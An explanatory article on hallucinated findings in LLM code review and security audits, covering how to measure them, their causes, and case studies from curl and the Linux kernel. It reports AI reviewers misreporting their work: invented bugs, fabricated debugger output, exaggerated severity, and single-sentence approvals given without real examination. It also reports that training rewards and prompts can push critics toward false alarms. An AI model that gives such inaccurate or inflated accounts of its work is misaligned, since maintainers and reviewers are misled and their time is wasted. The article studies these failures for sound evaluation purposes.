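# Hallucinated findings in LLM code review and security audits

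## What an AI code reviewer reports and how a report can be false

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it is added. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now do a growing share of this reading, and they also search finished programs for security flaws. They produce a list of findings, each a claim that a specific piece of code has a specific defect. Some findings describe defects that do not exist, because the model made up facts or drew a false conclusion from real code. These are called hallucinated findings.

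Models now write much of the new code, and people cannot read all of it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites telemetry from more than 10,000 developers showing that review time per proposed change rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. A common response is to have a second model review each change, so that model's errors can affect which code ships.

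### Changes, audits and vulnerabilities

Programmers keep a project's source code in a repository, which also stores the history of every change. A diff is the written form of one change. It shows only the regions of each file that differ, which programmers call hunks. A header gives the position of each hunk. For example, the header `@@ -5,8 +5,9 @@` in *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026) means that the hunk covers eight lines starting at line 5 of the old file and nine lines starting at line 5 of the new one. Below the header, a minus sign marks a deleted line and a plus sign marks an added one. If a changed line calls a function in another file, the diff shows the call but usually not what the function does.

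Programmers on the code-hosting site GitHub submit changes as pull requests. GitHub's *About pull requests* defines a pull request as a proposal to merge code from one branch (a separate line of work) into another. It brings together the discussion, automated test results and the diff, and reviewers comment on particular lines of the diff. Once reviewers approve the change and the required checks pass, someone merges it.

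A security audit examines existing code for ways to attack it, without focusing on a particular change. For instance, the network transfer tool curl had outside audits in 2016 and 2022. The security firm Trail of Bits then did a third, more limited audit of curl's code for the HTTP/3 web protocol, according to the project's post *curl HTTP/3 security audit* (2024).

Auditors and reviewers have long used static analysers, programs that examine source code without running it and flag whatever matches a rule, such as a variable that is read before it has a value. Simple ones are called linters. A static analyser can raise only the kinds of false alarm its rules allow, whereas a language model can raise any objection it can put into words. Many products combine the two. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the review service CodeRabbit feeds its model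 the output of more than 25 linters and security analysers.

A security audit looks for vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that an attacker can exploit to read data, alter it or put a system out of action. Bugs are a broader category that includes any fault that makes a program behave incorrectly. The official definition of a vulnerability comes from the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is an international scheme that gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier and a short public record. The organisations that assign the identifiers are often the makers of the software, and they must first judge whether a vulnerability exists. Under the rules, behaviour with no security impact should not qualify, nor should a well-documented change from the default settings that an authorised user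 made on purpose. A reviewer that sees only the source code can easily get either point wrong, since much of the answer lies in the documentation and in how people use the program.

### One review, step by step

*OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI code reviewer that Alibaba has released as open source. The software first drops files that it should not review, such as generated code and test data, then starts a separate agent for each remaining file. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. In each round, the model writes out its reasoning and chooses an action, ordinary software carries out the action, and the result goes into the model's input for the next round.

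At the start, the agent's input holds the diff of its one file, a checklist suited to that type of file, a list of the other files in the change and any background that the user has supplied. The rest of the repository is absent. To see more of it, the agent has to call one of its tools, which let it

- read up to 500 lines of a file,
- find files by name,
- search the repository for a piece of text,
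- view the diff of another changed file,
- submit a comment, or
- declare the review finished.

Suppose the change makes a function return an empty result instead of raising an error when it cannot find a user. A careful agent searches for the function's callers, opens one, sees that it would crash on an empty result, and submits a comment. But the loop doesn't require the agent to open the calling code first. The agent can submit the same comment on a guess, and the two comments would look alike to the programmer. The loop stops when the agent declares itself finished, or after 30 rounds.

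The comment contains text, a snippet of the code it refers to and, optionally, replacement code. Li and colleagues' software finds the line number itself by searching for the snippet in the diff, then in the whole file. It asks a model to locate the passage again only if both searches fail. A last step deletes comments that the diff contradicts.

Alibaba's agent can only read code, but other reviewers can also run it. Shen and colleagues gave theirs a command line and a copy of the repository in a sealed container, where the model could write and run its own tests. Security agents also use debuggers and fuzzers (programs that feed software many odd inputs until something breaks), according to *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, a survey of 100 papers by Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026). An auditing agent may follow a piece of data through the whole repository and then run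 a proof of concept, an input or program that shows whether an attacker can trigger a suspected flaw.

Commercial services add a rating to each finding. Anthropic's *Code Review* documents a service that reads pull requests with several agents at once. It labels a bug "Important" if it should be fixed before merging and "Pre-existing" if it was in the code before the change, and it labels a minor issue "Nit". One sample finding has a location (line 142 of `src/auth/session.ts`), the rating Important, and the claim that refreshing a login token can collide with logging out and leave an old session active. The four review agents in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) also had to state the impact of each issue. When Anthropic's service finds nothing, it posts that it detected no issues. That message is also a report, and a busy programmer will probably take it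 as an approval, although the service neither approves nor blocks changes.

### The ways a report can be wrong

The crudest errors are invented facts. In May 2025, Slashdot reported that Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, had complained about a stream of AI-written security reports. One of them alleged a flaw in curl's HTTP/3 code and referred to functions that do not exist. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder case from pull request comments, in which an agent warned that a change had removed necessary Java setup steps and would break the build. The developer replied that those steps had never existed. A text search is often enough to expose such errors.

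Wrong reasoning about real code takes longer to expose because the code the reviewer cites exists. Lin and colleagues reproduce a CodeRabbit comment, rated Critical, warning that code for loading successive pages of questions could request pages forever. CodeRabbit described the code correctly, but the program requests another page only if the server reports that one exists, so the endless loop could not happen. In another exchange, from Cynthia and colleagues, the agent warned about a problematic input, and the developer pointed to the check for it four lines above.

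Some comments fall between invention and bad reasoning. *HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a change that only makes a program fetch a user's record in the background. The model's comment warned of SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a program through its inputs. The comment named a real function from the diff, but the diff builds no database query.

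All of these are hallucinated findings, though some researchers use the word "hallucination" more narrowly. Cynthia and colleagues use it only for fabricated facts, and they put only 4 of the 67 discussions they classed as incorrect suggestions in that category. The other 63 were factually wrong in some other way or flagged a problem that did not exist.

A finding can also describe a real bug but misclassify it. For example, a reviewer might report a vulnerability because a download tool's progress counter overflows on very large files. If the overflow only makes the tool display the wrong percentage, an attacker gains nothing from it, and it is not a vulnerability under the CVE rules. The programmer should still fix it, but treating it as a security emergency would waste the time of whoever handles security reports.

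A report can also identify a real defect but overstate its severity, for example by labelling a misspelt log message Important. This matters because people use severity ratings to decide what to read first. In some reports the inflation was deliberate. According to Slashdot, one AI-written submission to curl still contained the instruction "and make it sound alarming".

Some review comments are true but hardly worth making. CodeRabbit once suggested replacing a series of plain test statements with a loop, and the developer replied that the existing version was readable enough. Lin and colleagues also describe comments that repeat a known problem or fall outside the purpose of the change. These comments are not hallucinations, though some studies count them as false. They do take up developers' attention, and 39% of the developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations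 to Code Review Practices* (2026) complained of too many comments.

Lastly, a reviewer can approve code that it did not properly examine, which leaves no finding to check. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compares AI and human reviews of instruction files, the documents that tell coding agents how to work in a repository. Of 446 reviews by OpenAI's Codex, 141 were single-sentence dismissals that did not engage with the content. Brevity alone is weak evidence of a poor review, since a sound file needs only one sentence. In a clearer failure, another tool, OpenCode, praised a file for its correct folder structure even though the file mentioned a directory that did not exist. A human reviewer had objected to that same error.

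### Four measures

Two measures apply to lists of findings. Precision is the share of reported findings that are real. Recall is the share of the real defects that the reviewer reports. Li and colleagues tested their system on 200 pull requests for which experts had verified 1,505 comments. With the model Claude Opus 4.6 it produced 889 comments, and 301 of them matched one of the experts', for a precision of 34% and a recall of 20%. (A comment without a match is not always false, which is one reason why published rates disagree.)

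The other two measures apply when the reviewer gives a verdict on a whole piece of code. The false alarm rate is the share of correct code samples that the reviewer rejects, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong samples that it approves. Calculating them requires knowing which samples are correct. Shen and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that builds review gates, used 90 patches (small code changes) that AI agents had written for the web framework Django. All 90 passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Three Claude models each reviewed every patch at three levels of effort, for a total of 810 reviews. The combined verdicts were as follows.

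| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches | 205 | 290 | 495 |
| Correct patches | 27 | 288 | 315 |

The false acceptance rate is 290 out of 495 (59%), and the false alarm rate is 27 out of 315 (9%). If each rejection counts as one finding, recall is 205 out of 495 (41%) and precision is 205 out of 232 (88%). The false acceptance rate may somewhat overstate the models' errors, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter tests check.

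A false alarm rate of 9% does not imply a precision of 91%, because the false alarm rate is a share of correct samples and precision is a share of rejections. Precision is close to 91% here only because wrong patches outnumber correct ones in this sample. Shen and colleagues count about one wrong patch in six among the Django patches that pass the ordinary tests. With 600 patches in that proportion and the same error rates, the reviewer would reject about 41 of the 100 wrong patches and about 43 of the 500 correct ones, and its precision would drop to 49%.

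The false-alarm rate and the rate of accepting wrong patches are each of little use alone, because a reviewer can avoid all false alarms by approving everything, or avoid accepting any wrong patch by rejecting everything.

A correct verdict can also rest on a hallucinated finding. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of models that review hardware designs, includes an audit of the reasons given for 1,309 correct detections of faulty modules. In 94% of them, the model cited the real defect. In one exception, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module with a faulty reset but never mentioned the reset. Instead, they reported a construct that the design language allows as the defect. Scoring only the verdicts would count both models as correct, but an engineer who followed their advice would have changed the wrong line.

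## How false-positive rates are counted

"False-positive rate" has two common meanings. Statisticians mean the share of problem-free cases that get flagged, while programmers often mean the share of findings that are wrong, which is one minus precision. Both rates also depend on who decides what counts as wrong, so the same review comments can get very different scores.

### One set of comments, two error rates

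Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench*, built a test for AI reviewers out of bugs that had slipped into real projects. They took the bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of bug reports from open-source Python projects, each with the patch that fixed the problem. For each bug, they

1. restored the code as it stood just before the fix and noted which lines the fix removed,
2. used the command `git blame` to find the commits that had added those lines,
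3. looked up the pull request behind those commits, and dropped the bug unless there was exactly one,
4. had a language model judge whether a careful review could have caught the bug, and dropped the bug if not, and
5. had a model rewrite the bug report as a short description of the defect.

The researchers ended up with 584 pull requests, each paired with one bug it had introduced. They checked 174 of these pairs by hand and used those in their experiments.

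In the simplest experiment, GPT-5.2 read the title, description and diff of each pull request once and returned a list of comments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then gave each comment one of three labels. A "bug hit" identifies the known bug or relates to it. A "valid suggestion" makes a sound point about something else. "Noise" is incorrect, irrelevant or not worth acting on. Pereira and colleagues define recall as bug hits divided by known bugs, and precision as bug hits divided by all comments. Their "usefulness rate" is the sum of bug hits and valid suggestions, divided by all comments.

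The counts here are calculated from the reported percentages. A recall of 27.01% on 174 known bugs is 47 hits. If those hits are 3.56% of the comments, there were about 1,320 comments. With 83.63% of the comments rated useful, about 216 were noise. The false-positive rate is therefore more than 96% if only comments that identify the known bug count as correct, and about 16% if other valid suggestions count too.

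The answer key in this test has one bug per pull request, but GPT-5.2 made 1,320 comments on the 174 pull requests, or between seven and eight on each. Even if it had found every bug, its precision would have been only 13%.

Another reviewer used Reflexion, a technique in which a model criticises and revises its own work. GPT-5.2 wrote a review, then got it back with instructions to look for bugs it had missed, remove only obvious false positives, and keep a comment when in doubt.

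| GPT-5.2 reviewer | Comments | Bug hits | Valid suggestions | Noise | Precision | Noise share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 1,320 | 47 | 1,057 | 216 | 3.6% | 16% |
| Reflexion | 1,118 | 57 | 682 | 379 | 5.1% | 34% |

The Reflexion reviewer scores better on precision but much worse on noise. It found ten more bugs but also made 163 more noise comments. It made 375 fewer valid suggestions, which raised its precision because the formula counts valid suggestions as errors. With the smaller GPT-5-mini, Reflexion doubled the noise share from 26% to 52%.

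The second look may not explain all of this, because the starting prompts also differed. The single-pass prompt asked for potential bugs, unhandled edge cases and performance problems, while the Reflexion prompt asked only for issues the model was confident were real.

### Who decides what is false

Precision in CR-Bench is low mainly because the answer key is short, so real problems missing from it count as false positives. The same happens to genuine older bugs when researchers plant bugs in working code and list only the planted ones. Other benchmarks use the original human reviewers' comments as the key, which leaves out any problems those reviewers missed.

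*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a key leaves out. The original reviewers of its 200 pull requests had supplied 391 usable comments. Six language models then reviewed the same changes, and 80 senior engineers checked 2,145 of the models' comments. This added 1,114 entries to the key, for a total of 1,505. Under the original key, making any of those added comments would have lowered a reviewer's precision, even though the comments were correct.

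The longer key is still incomplete, and it may favour the five models that Zhang and colleagues scored, since all five contributed to it. A newer model that finds a different problem gets no credit for it, because no engineer has checked that comment.

Model judges also make errors. The judge in CR-Bench received the description of the known bug, the names of the files that the fix changed and the comment itself, but not the diff. It could therefore check whether the comment matched the known bug, but not whether a function mentioned in the comment exists or whether the code already guards against the problem. A plausible hallucinated finding could easily pass as a valid suggestion. Noise also includes remarks that are true but trivial, so the 16% is a poor estimate of hallucinations and could be too high or too low.

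LLM judges do better when they only have to compare an explanation with a known answer. Sun and Meng (2026), in *DREA*, used GPT-4.1 to judge whether another model had explained a vulnerability correctly, giving it the official description and the code change that fixed the flaw. In a check of 50 cases, two security researchers agreed with GPT-4.1 on 96% and 94% of them, and with each other on 92%. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, used GPT-5 for a similar comparison. Experts overturned 9% of the mismatches it reported and 1.5% of the matches. Pereira and colleagues report no such check of their judge, which had the harder task of assessing claims that were not in the answer key.

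A judge model can misread even a plain verdict. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, had three judge models reread the security verdicts of 68 models. Scores typically changed little, but one judge often read "not vulnerable" as "vulnerable", which cut the share of test items that GPT-5.2 got right from 11.1% to 6.4%. Sometimes there is no answer key, and the judge's opinion is the only label. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) uses OpenAI's Codex to decide which warnings are true, then estimates the share of false ones.

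Field studies often count a comment as correct if the developer acts on it instead. But developers also ignore true comments because they are busy or don't care about the point. The developer who declined CodeRabbit's suggestion to use a loop was not disputing any fact. Others may accept an unnecessary change because it is harmless and accepting it is quicker than arguing.

Tests can mislabel patches, even though they seem more objective. A test based on the official fix may check the name of a helper function or the exact wording of an error message, which the original request never specified. A patch that does the job differently is then labeled wrong, as Shen and colleagues found for seven of their patches, and a reviewer that rightly approves it appears to have missed a bug. Weak tests let a faulty patch pass as correct, so a reviewer that spots the fault is counted as raising a false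 alarm.

### Why benchmark precision does not carry over to clean code

Even with perfect labels, precision depends on how much of the code is defective, as the Django patches showed. Suppose that a share *d* of the samples is defective, and that the reviewer has recall *R* and false alarm rate *F*. Of *N* samples, *d* × *N* are defective, and the reviewer rejects *R* × *d* × *N* of them. The remaining (1 − *d*) × *N* are correct, and it wrongly rejects *F* × (1 − *d*) × *N*. Dividing the right rejections by all rejections gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

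precision = *R* × *d* / (*R* × *d* + *F* × (1 − *d*))

Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort had the best combination of error rates in Shen and colleagues' study. It rejected 30 of 55 wrong patches (*R* = 54.5%) and 2 of 35 correct ones (*F* = 5.7%). At those rates, 10,000 patches would give the following results.

| | 50% defective | 1% defective |
|---|---|---|
| Defective patches rejected | 2,727 | 55 |
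| Correct patches rejected | 286 | 566 |
| Precision | 91% | 9% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns, but the second contains very few incorrect patches, and flagging even a small share of its 9,900 correct ones produces many false alarms. The 9% precision is a rough estimate because the false alarm rate comes from only 35 patches. A 95% interval for that rate runs from about 2% to 19%, which would put precision anywhere between 3% and 26%.

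A defect share of 1% is plausible for security audits. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) presents PrimeVul, a dataset of 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 harmless ones, so about 3% are vulnerable. The functions come from commits that fixed security flaws, so the share in an ordinary project is probably lower. Accuracy is also a poor measure at such shares, because a program that declares every function safe is right about 97% of the time on PrimeVul.

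Test sets often contain a far higher proportion of vulnerable code than real codebases do. *Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) uses a benchmark with 452 vulnerable cases and 778 safe ones. A tool that flagged every case, with no analysis, would have a precision of 37%.

The share of defective patches also affects how reliable an approval is. If 16.7% of incoming patches are wrong, 83.3% are correct before any review, and Shen and colleagues calculate that 91.2% of the patches Opus approves at high effort are correct. If half of incoming patches are wrong, the share of approved patches that are correct drops to 67.5%.

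The formula assumes that recall and the false alarm rate are the same across codebases, which may not be true. Benchmarks often contain deliberately difficult correct code, such as a repaired function that looks almost identical to the broken one. Reviewers may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code, in which case the formula underestimates precision there. A team that wants a reliable figure has to measure the false alarm rate on code like its own.

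### Youden's J

Youden's J avoids the problem of the defect share by leaving precision out. It is recall minus the false alarm rate, or *R* − *F*. Recall is measured only on defective samples and the false alarm rate only on correct ones, so adding more correct code doesn't systematically change either. Opus 5.5 at high effort scores 0.545 − 0.057, or 0.49. A tool that flags everything has a recall and a false alarm rate of 1, so its J is zero. A tool that flags code at random also scores zero on average, however often it flags. According to *QASecClaw* (2026), J is the main ranking measure of the OWASP Benchmark, a test suite for security scanners.

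J treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, which rarely suits a team with mostly clean code. A reviewer with a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 41% has the same J as Opus, 0.49. But when 1% of the code is defective, that reviewer's precision is 2%, compared with 9% for Opus. CR-Bench can't be used to calculate J or a false alarm rate, because both require correct samples and every pull request in CR-Bench contains a bug.

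*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) shows that an imperfect judge shrinks the difference between two models to the real difference multiplied by the judge's J. If 10% of one reviewer's comments are noise and 30% of another's are, a judge with a J of 0.8 will on average report a gap of 16 percentage points instead of 20. The real gap between the two GPT-5.2 reviewers in CR-Bench may therefore be wider than the measured one, if the judge had the same error rates for both.

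### Testing the vulnerable and the repaired version

A model can score well on a mixed set of functions by flagging whatever looks risky, such as any code that copies memory. To detect this, Ding and colleagues paired vulnerable functions in PrimeVul with their repaired versions, keeping only pairs that shared at least 80% of their text. They also used stricter labels, because earlier datasets had marked every function changed by a security fix as vulnerable. In a sample of such functions from CodeXGLUE, a popular dataset, only 24% were actually vulnerable.

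For each pair of vulnerable and repaired code, the model can get both versions right, flag both, clear both, or get both wrong by clearing the vulnerable version and flagging the repaired one. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, got both right in 12.9% of pairs, compared with 22.7% for random guessing. Ding and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was no better than guessing.

Cichoń and Dmitruk's September 2026 study shows why it is misleading to compare models with a coin flip by the share of pairs they get right. A coin gives different answers to the two versions of a function half the time, so it gets about 25% of pairs right and about 25% exactly backwards. Language models usually give two nearly identical functions the same answer, which keeps both figures low. By the share of correct pairs alone, a coin would beat 65 of the 68 models tested.

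They therefore subtract the reversed pairs from the correct ones, and the result equals Youden's J, which is recall minus the false alarm rate. Recall counts the pairs that the model got right plus those where it flagged both versions. The false alarm rate counts the reversed pairs plus those where it flagged both, so the pairs with two flags cancel out. The table gives this score for GPT-4 on PrimeVul and for three newer models on 1,000 pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk drew from several sources, including PrimeVul.

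| Model | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Recall | False alarm rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.9% | 54.3% | 24.5% | 8.3% | 67% | 63% | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 93% | 84% | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 71% | 55% | 0.16 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 78% | 57% | 0.22 |

GPT-4 did slightly better than chance. GPT-5.2 found 93% of the vulnerable functions, but largely because it flagged nearly everything. It had the highest F1, a widely used score that combines precision and recall, of the seven commercially hosted models on these pairs. Its F1 was 0.67, which is what a program that flags every function would get on a balanced test. Across six sets of pairs, F1 closely tracked how often a model flagged both the vulnerable and the safe version, and was almost unrelated to how often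 it got both right.

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) reports a similar shift between two DeepSeek configurations tested on 187 PrimeVul pairs. The configuration with reasoning found 78% of the vulnerable versions, compared with 45% for the one without. But it also flagged far more repaired functions, and J was lower, at about 0.14 compared with 0.18. Recall alone would have made this look like a large improvement.

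Low scores on single functions may understate how well models would do in a real audit, because whether a function is safe often depends on code elsewhere. Ding and colleagues admit that the task may sometimes be impossible even for a person. Sun and Meng tested whether the surrounding code helps, using 100 pairs of Python functions and their full repositories. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a J of 0.07 when it saw only the function and 0.35 when it could send a smaller model to search the repository and report back. When DeepSeek searched the repository itself, J was only 0.09, because its false alarm rate rose to 64%.

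Pairs also leave some labels uncertain, because a repaired function is free of one particular flaw but may have others. Sun and Meng count any flag on a repaired function as a false positive, even if the model names a different and possibly real vulnerability. Lu and colleagues count such a flag as correct when the judge accepts the model's reasoning. On vulnerable code, they give no credit when a model flags the right function for the wrong reason. Under that rule, the recall of Sun and Meng's best system would fall from 80% to 36%, because it flagged 80 of the 100 vulnerable functions but its explanation matched the documented flaw in only 36.

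## How a model comes to report a bug that is not there

A reviewer who reports a bug claims that the flagged line does a certain thing, that some caller or input can make it fail, and that the programmer did not intend the result. The model can see the line, but the evidence for the other two claims may be in another file, in the manual for a newer version of a library, or only in the programmer's head. If the model doesn't look for that evidence or cannot get it, it can only assume whatever is usual in similar code.

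### Missing context

Often the missing piece is a check in a file that the model did not open. Lin and colleagues describe a CodeRabbit comment warning that nothing validated some newly added endpoint types. The developer replied that a method called `isValidWSAPI()`, in another part of the project, did so. A type definition can rule out a bug in the same way. Take this function in the language Rust:

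```rust
fn average(total: u32, count: Count) -> u32 { total / count }
```

A reviewer that sees only a line dividing by a value of type `Count` may warn of a division by zero. The warning is false if another file defines `Count` as `NonZeroU32`, a number type that cannot hold zero.

A model can also be shown the check that rules out a bug and fail to recognise it. In December 2025 an AI reviewer for Linux's networking code warned that the pointer `user` might be NULL, meaning that it points to nothing and that reading data through it would usually crash the program. A human reviewer could not rule this out either. Jonas Gorski (2025), who had written the change, answered on the kernel's mailing list that `user` could be NULL at that point, but the next condition skips every such case. That condition only lets through ports that belong to the same network bridge, and a port cannot join a bridge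 without the device that `user` points to. Chris Mason (2025), who develops the reviewer's prompts, reproduced the false alarm and revised the instructions on NULL pointers. A day later Mason wrote that the check was at the limit of what Claude could work out without networking-specific advice. Newer models may well do better.

Lin and colleagues attribute about four times as many of CodeRabbit's false positives to misreadings of the code under review as to unread files. In one such misreading, CodeRabbit warned that a function used two names without importing them, which would crash the program. The developer explained that the change had removed the function along with its imports.

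A model with outdated knowledge may claim that a real feature does not exist. Python 3.14, released in October 2025, accepts the line `except ValueError, TypeError:`, which earlier versions of Python 3 reject as a syntax error. A model that learned Python from older code could easily report it as a bug. Private code poses a similar problem. In *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, a survey of 60 papers, Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) warn that models are more likely to invent things about private codebases and interfaces, which their training data hardly cover.

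Security findings also depend on a path from the attacker to the code, and a model may simply assume one. For example, this Python function passes text to the operating system's command line:

```python
def backup(folder):
    subprocess.run("tar czf backup.tgz " + folder, shell=True)
```

If a function puts `folder` into a shell command and `folder` comes from a web form, an attacker can add a second command and take over the server. The same code has nothing to exploit if its only caller passes a fixed folder name. In an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) calls AI great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context.

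Finally, a model may read an intended design as an error. CodeRabbit asked one developer to add error handling to a function, and the developer replied that the code was a prototype and deliberately had none. The comment was accurate about the code, so it was a hallucinated finding only if it presented the omission as a mistake. CodeRabbit also advised against storing a Slack user's ID in a field called `state`, for security reasons. The developer answered that a later step needed the ID, so Lin and colleagues cite the comment as a false positive caused by a poor grasp of the system's design. But the developer's answer doesn't show that storing the ID there was safe, and the warning may have been right.

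### A null dereference that no caller could cause

Models also match familiar bug patterns without checking the conditions that make them dangerous. A patch to the Linux kernel from April 2026 shows how convincing the result can be. Michael Neuling (2026) submitted it under the title *riscv: mm: Fix NULL pointer dereference in __set_memory*, and disclosed that he had used Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor. The code in question changes the permissions of a stretch of memory, for instance to make it read-only. It contains these two lines:

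```c
area = find_vm_area((void *)start);
page_start = (start - (unsigned long)area->addr) >> PAGE_SHIFT;
```

The first line looks up the record of the memory area that contains the address `start`. If no area contains it, `find_vm_area()` returns NULL, and the second line then crashes the kernel by reading `area->addr`. Neuling's patch added a check between the two lines that returns an error instead.

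The description also included a response to an obvious objection. The kernel checks before the lookup that the address lies in the range set aside for such areas, but an address can lie in that range without belonging to any area currently in use. The argument is correct up to this point. For the bug to exist, some part of the kernel must also pass such an address to `__set_memory()`, and the patch description included no example of code that does.

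David Hildenbrand, a kernel maintainer, asked which caller would do that. Neuling answered that none would, and withdrew the claim along with two others, as Hildenbrand's next message shows. Hildenbrand thought another of the five patches in the series was reasonable but not critical.

A different developer had proposed the same four-line check a month earlier, without mentioning an AI tool, because the kernel's code for other processor types has one. Lorenzo Stoakes (2026) explained that the RISC-V code in question doesn't need it because it has already identified the kind of memory by checking the address range. The other versions don't check the range first, so they need the NULL result to detect memory of another kind. Callers also pass the addresses of memory that is in use. A typical caller allocates memory, fills it with code and then asks the kernel to make it read-only, so the lookup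 finds the area that the caller has just created.

Listing the callers and where each one gets the address it passes would have settled the question before anyone sent a patch. Either a caller that could pass an unused address or a crash report from a running system would have shown that the bug was real. Stoakes argued that a crash report would surely have turned up by now if the case could occur. The check would do little harm and might help if someone later adds a caller that passes an unused address. But it was false to call the check a fix for an existing bug, and doing so could have led maintainers to copy it into older kernel versions.

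In the April discussion, kernel developer Mike Rapoport said that language models generally tend to write overly defensive code and raise theoretical concerns. Hildenbrand agreed and urged people to check the output before sending it.

### Pressure to find something

A request can presuppose a bug. In 2023 someone asked Bard, then Google's chatbot, to find a vulnerability in curl and sent the answer to the project. According to Stenberg, Bard had hallucinated it. Instructions can also discourage a model from dropping weak findings. CR-Bench, for example, includes an instruction to keep a comment when in doubt.

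Training can have the same effect. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this. It describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Paid contractors ranked several critiques of the same code by overall quality. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT then trained to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Its reward was therefore a prediction of what the contractors would like, and did not directly test whether a bug existed.

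The contractors' instructions favoured accurate, concise critiques without nitpicks. But most of the training code contained bugs that contractors had planted, partly because many ordinary answers have no serious faults to learn from. CriticGPT was therefore trained on little bug-free code, which may have encouraged false alarms, although McAleese and colleagues did not test that. Critics trained without the planted bugs were much worse at finding bugs.

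CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, but it also produced more invented bugs and nitpicks, though fewer than ChatGPT. The models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones, since a longer list of complaints is more likely to include a real bug.

McAleese and colleagues could adjust this trade-off without retraining the model. Their software made CriticGPT write 28 candidate critiques of each piece of code, then chose the one with the highest value of

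reward model's score + length modifier × number of comments.

As an illustration, suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4. If a length modifier adds 0.1 for each comment, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, and the software picks the shorter critique. If it adds 0.3, the totals are 1.6 and 1.9, and the software picks the longer one. Higher modifiers gave more complete critiques but also more false complaints. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting was best, and still considered the rate of invented bugs and nitpicks quite high. Their tests used short pieces of code, without a repository to search.

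*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) shows that false alarms can become more common during training even when they are never rewarded. Bottman and Oblomkov trained two small code models on short Python functions, half of them correct and half with one planted error. The answer "correct" always earned a fixed reward. The answer "buggy" had to include an input that would make the function fail, and it earned a reward only if the function did fail on that input, so calling a correct function buggy was never rewarded.

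In one setting, attempts to expose a buggy function initially earned twice as much on average as answering "correct". Both models ended training with false alarm rates of about 20%, close to where they began. When attempts earned three times as much, the rates rose from 20% to 55% for one model and from 26% to 48% for the other, and they were higher earlier in training, at 87% and 70%. But the models also found 93% and 87% of the buggy functions.

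This happens because training on one function also changes the answers to others. Each reward for correctly answering "buggy" makes that answer more likely for every function, and if the reward is large enough, it outweighs what the model learns from the correct functions. When Bottman and Oblomkov left the correct functions out of training in another run, the share of correct functions that the model recognised as correct fell from 80% to zero within 30 steps. They ran each of these settings once per model, so the exact rates may not hold for other models, especially large commercial ones.

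One alternative is to reward a model for correct verdicts, whether or not it reports a bug. *SWE-Critix* (2026) does this for a model that judges the work of coding agents, checking its verdicts against unit test results. Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, similarly train a critic to predict whether a program will pass its tests. They note that critics in coding systems usually get instructions but no such training. If the tests are weak, these models would still learn some wrong verdicts.

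### Fabricated evidence

Some false reports include what looks like test output. Stenberg's October talk describes one that the curl project received. The function named in the report does not exist, the crash does not happen, and the debugger session and register contents are made up. (A debugger pauses a program so a programmer can inspect it, and registers are small storage slots in the processor.) Stenberg doesn't name the report in his slides, but the description fits *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, which a user called evilginx (2025) submitted on 4 May 2025. He also lists that report in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), his collection of false AI reports.

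The submission describes a malicious server that makes two streams of data depend on each other, which supposedly corrupts curl's memory. It supplies code for the server, a launch script and commands for the debugger gdb. In the debugger output, curl crashes at an exact memory address inside `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`. Stenberg replied that no function had that name, according to The New Stack. The name is plausible because ngtcp2 is a real library that curl can use for HTTP/3.

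The register value in the submission, `0x4141414141414141`, is plausible too. 41 is the hexadecimal code for the letter A, and the malicious server sends long runs of As, so a textbook memory overwrite would leave this value. But the crash appears under the heading "Expected Output", so it is a prediction rather than a record of a real crash. The server patch also identifies two versions of a file as `1a2b3c4` and `d4e5f6a`. The version-control program git computes such identifiers from the file's contents, but these look more like placeholders.

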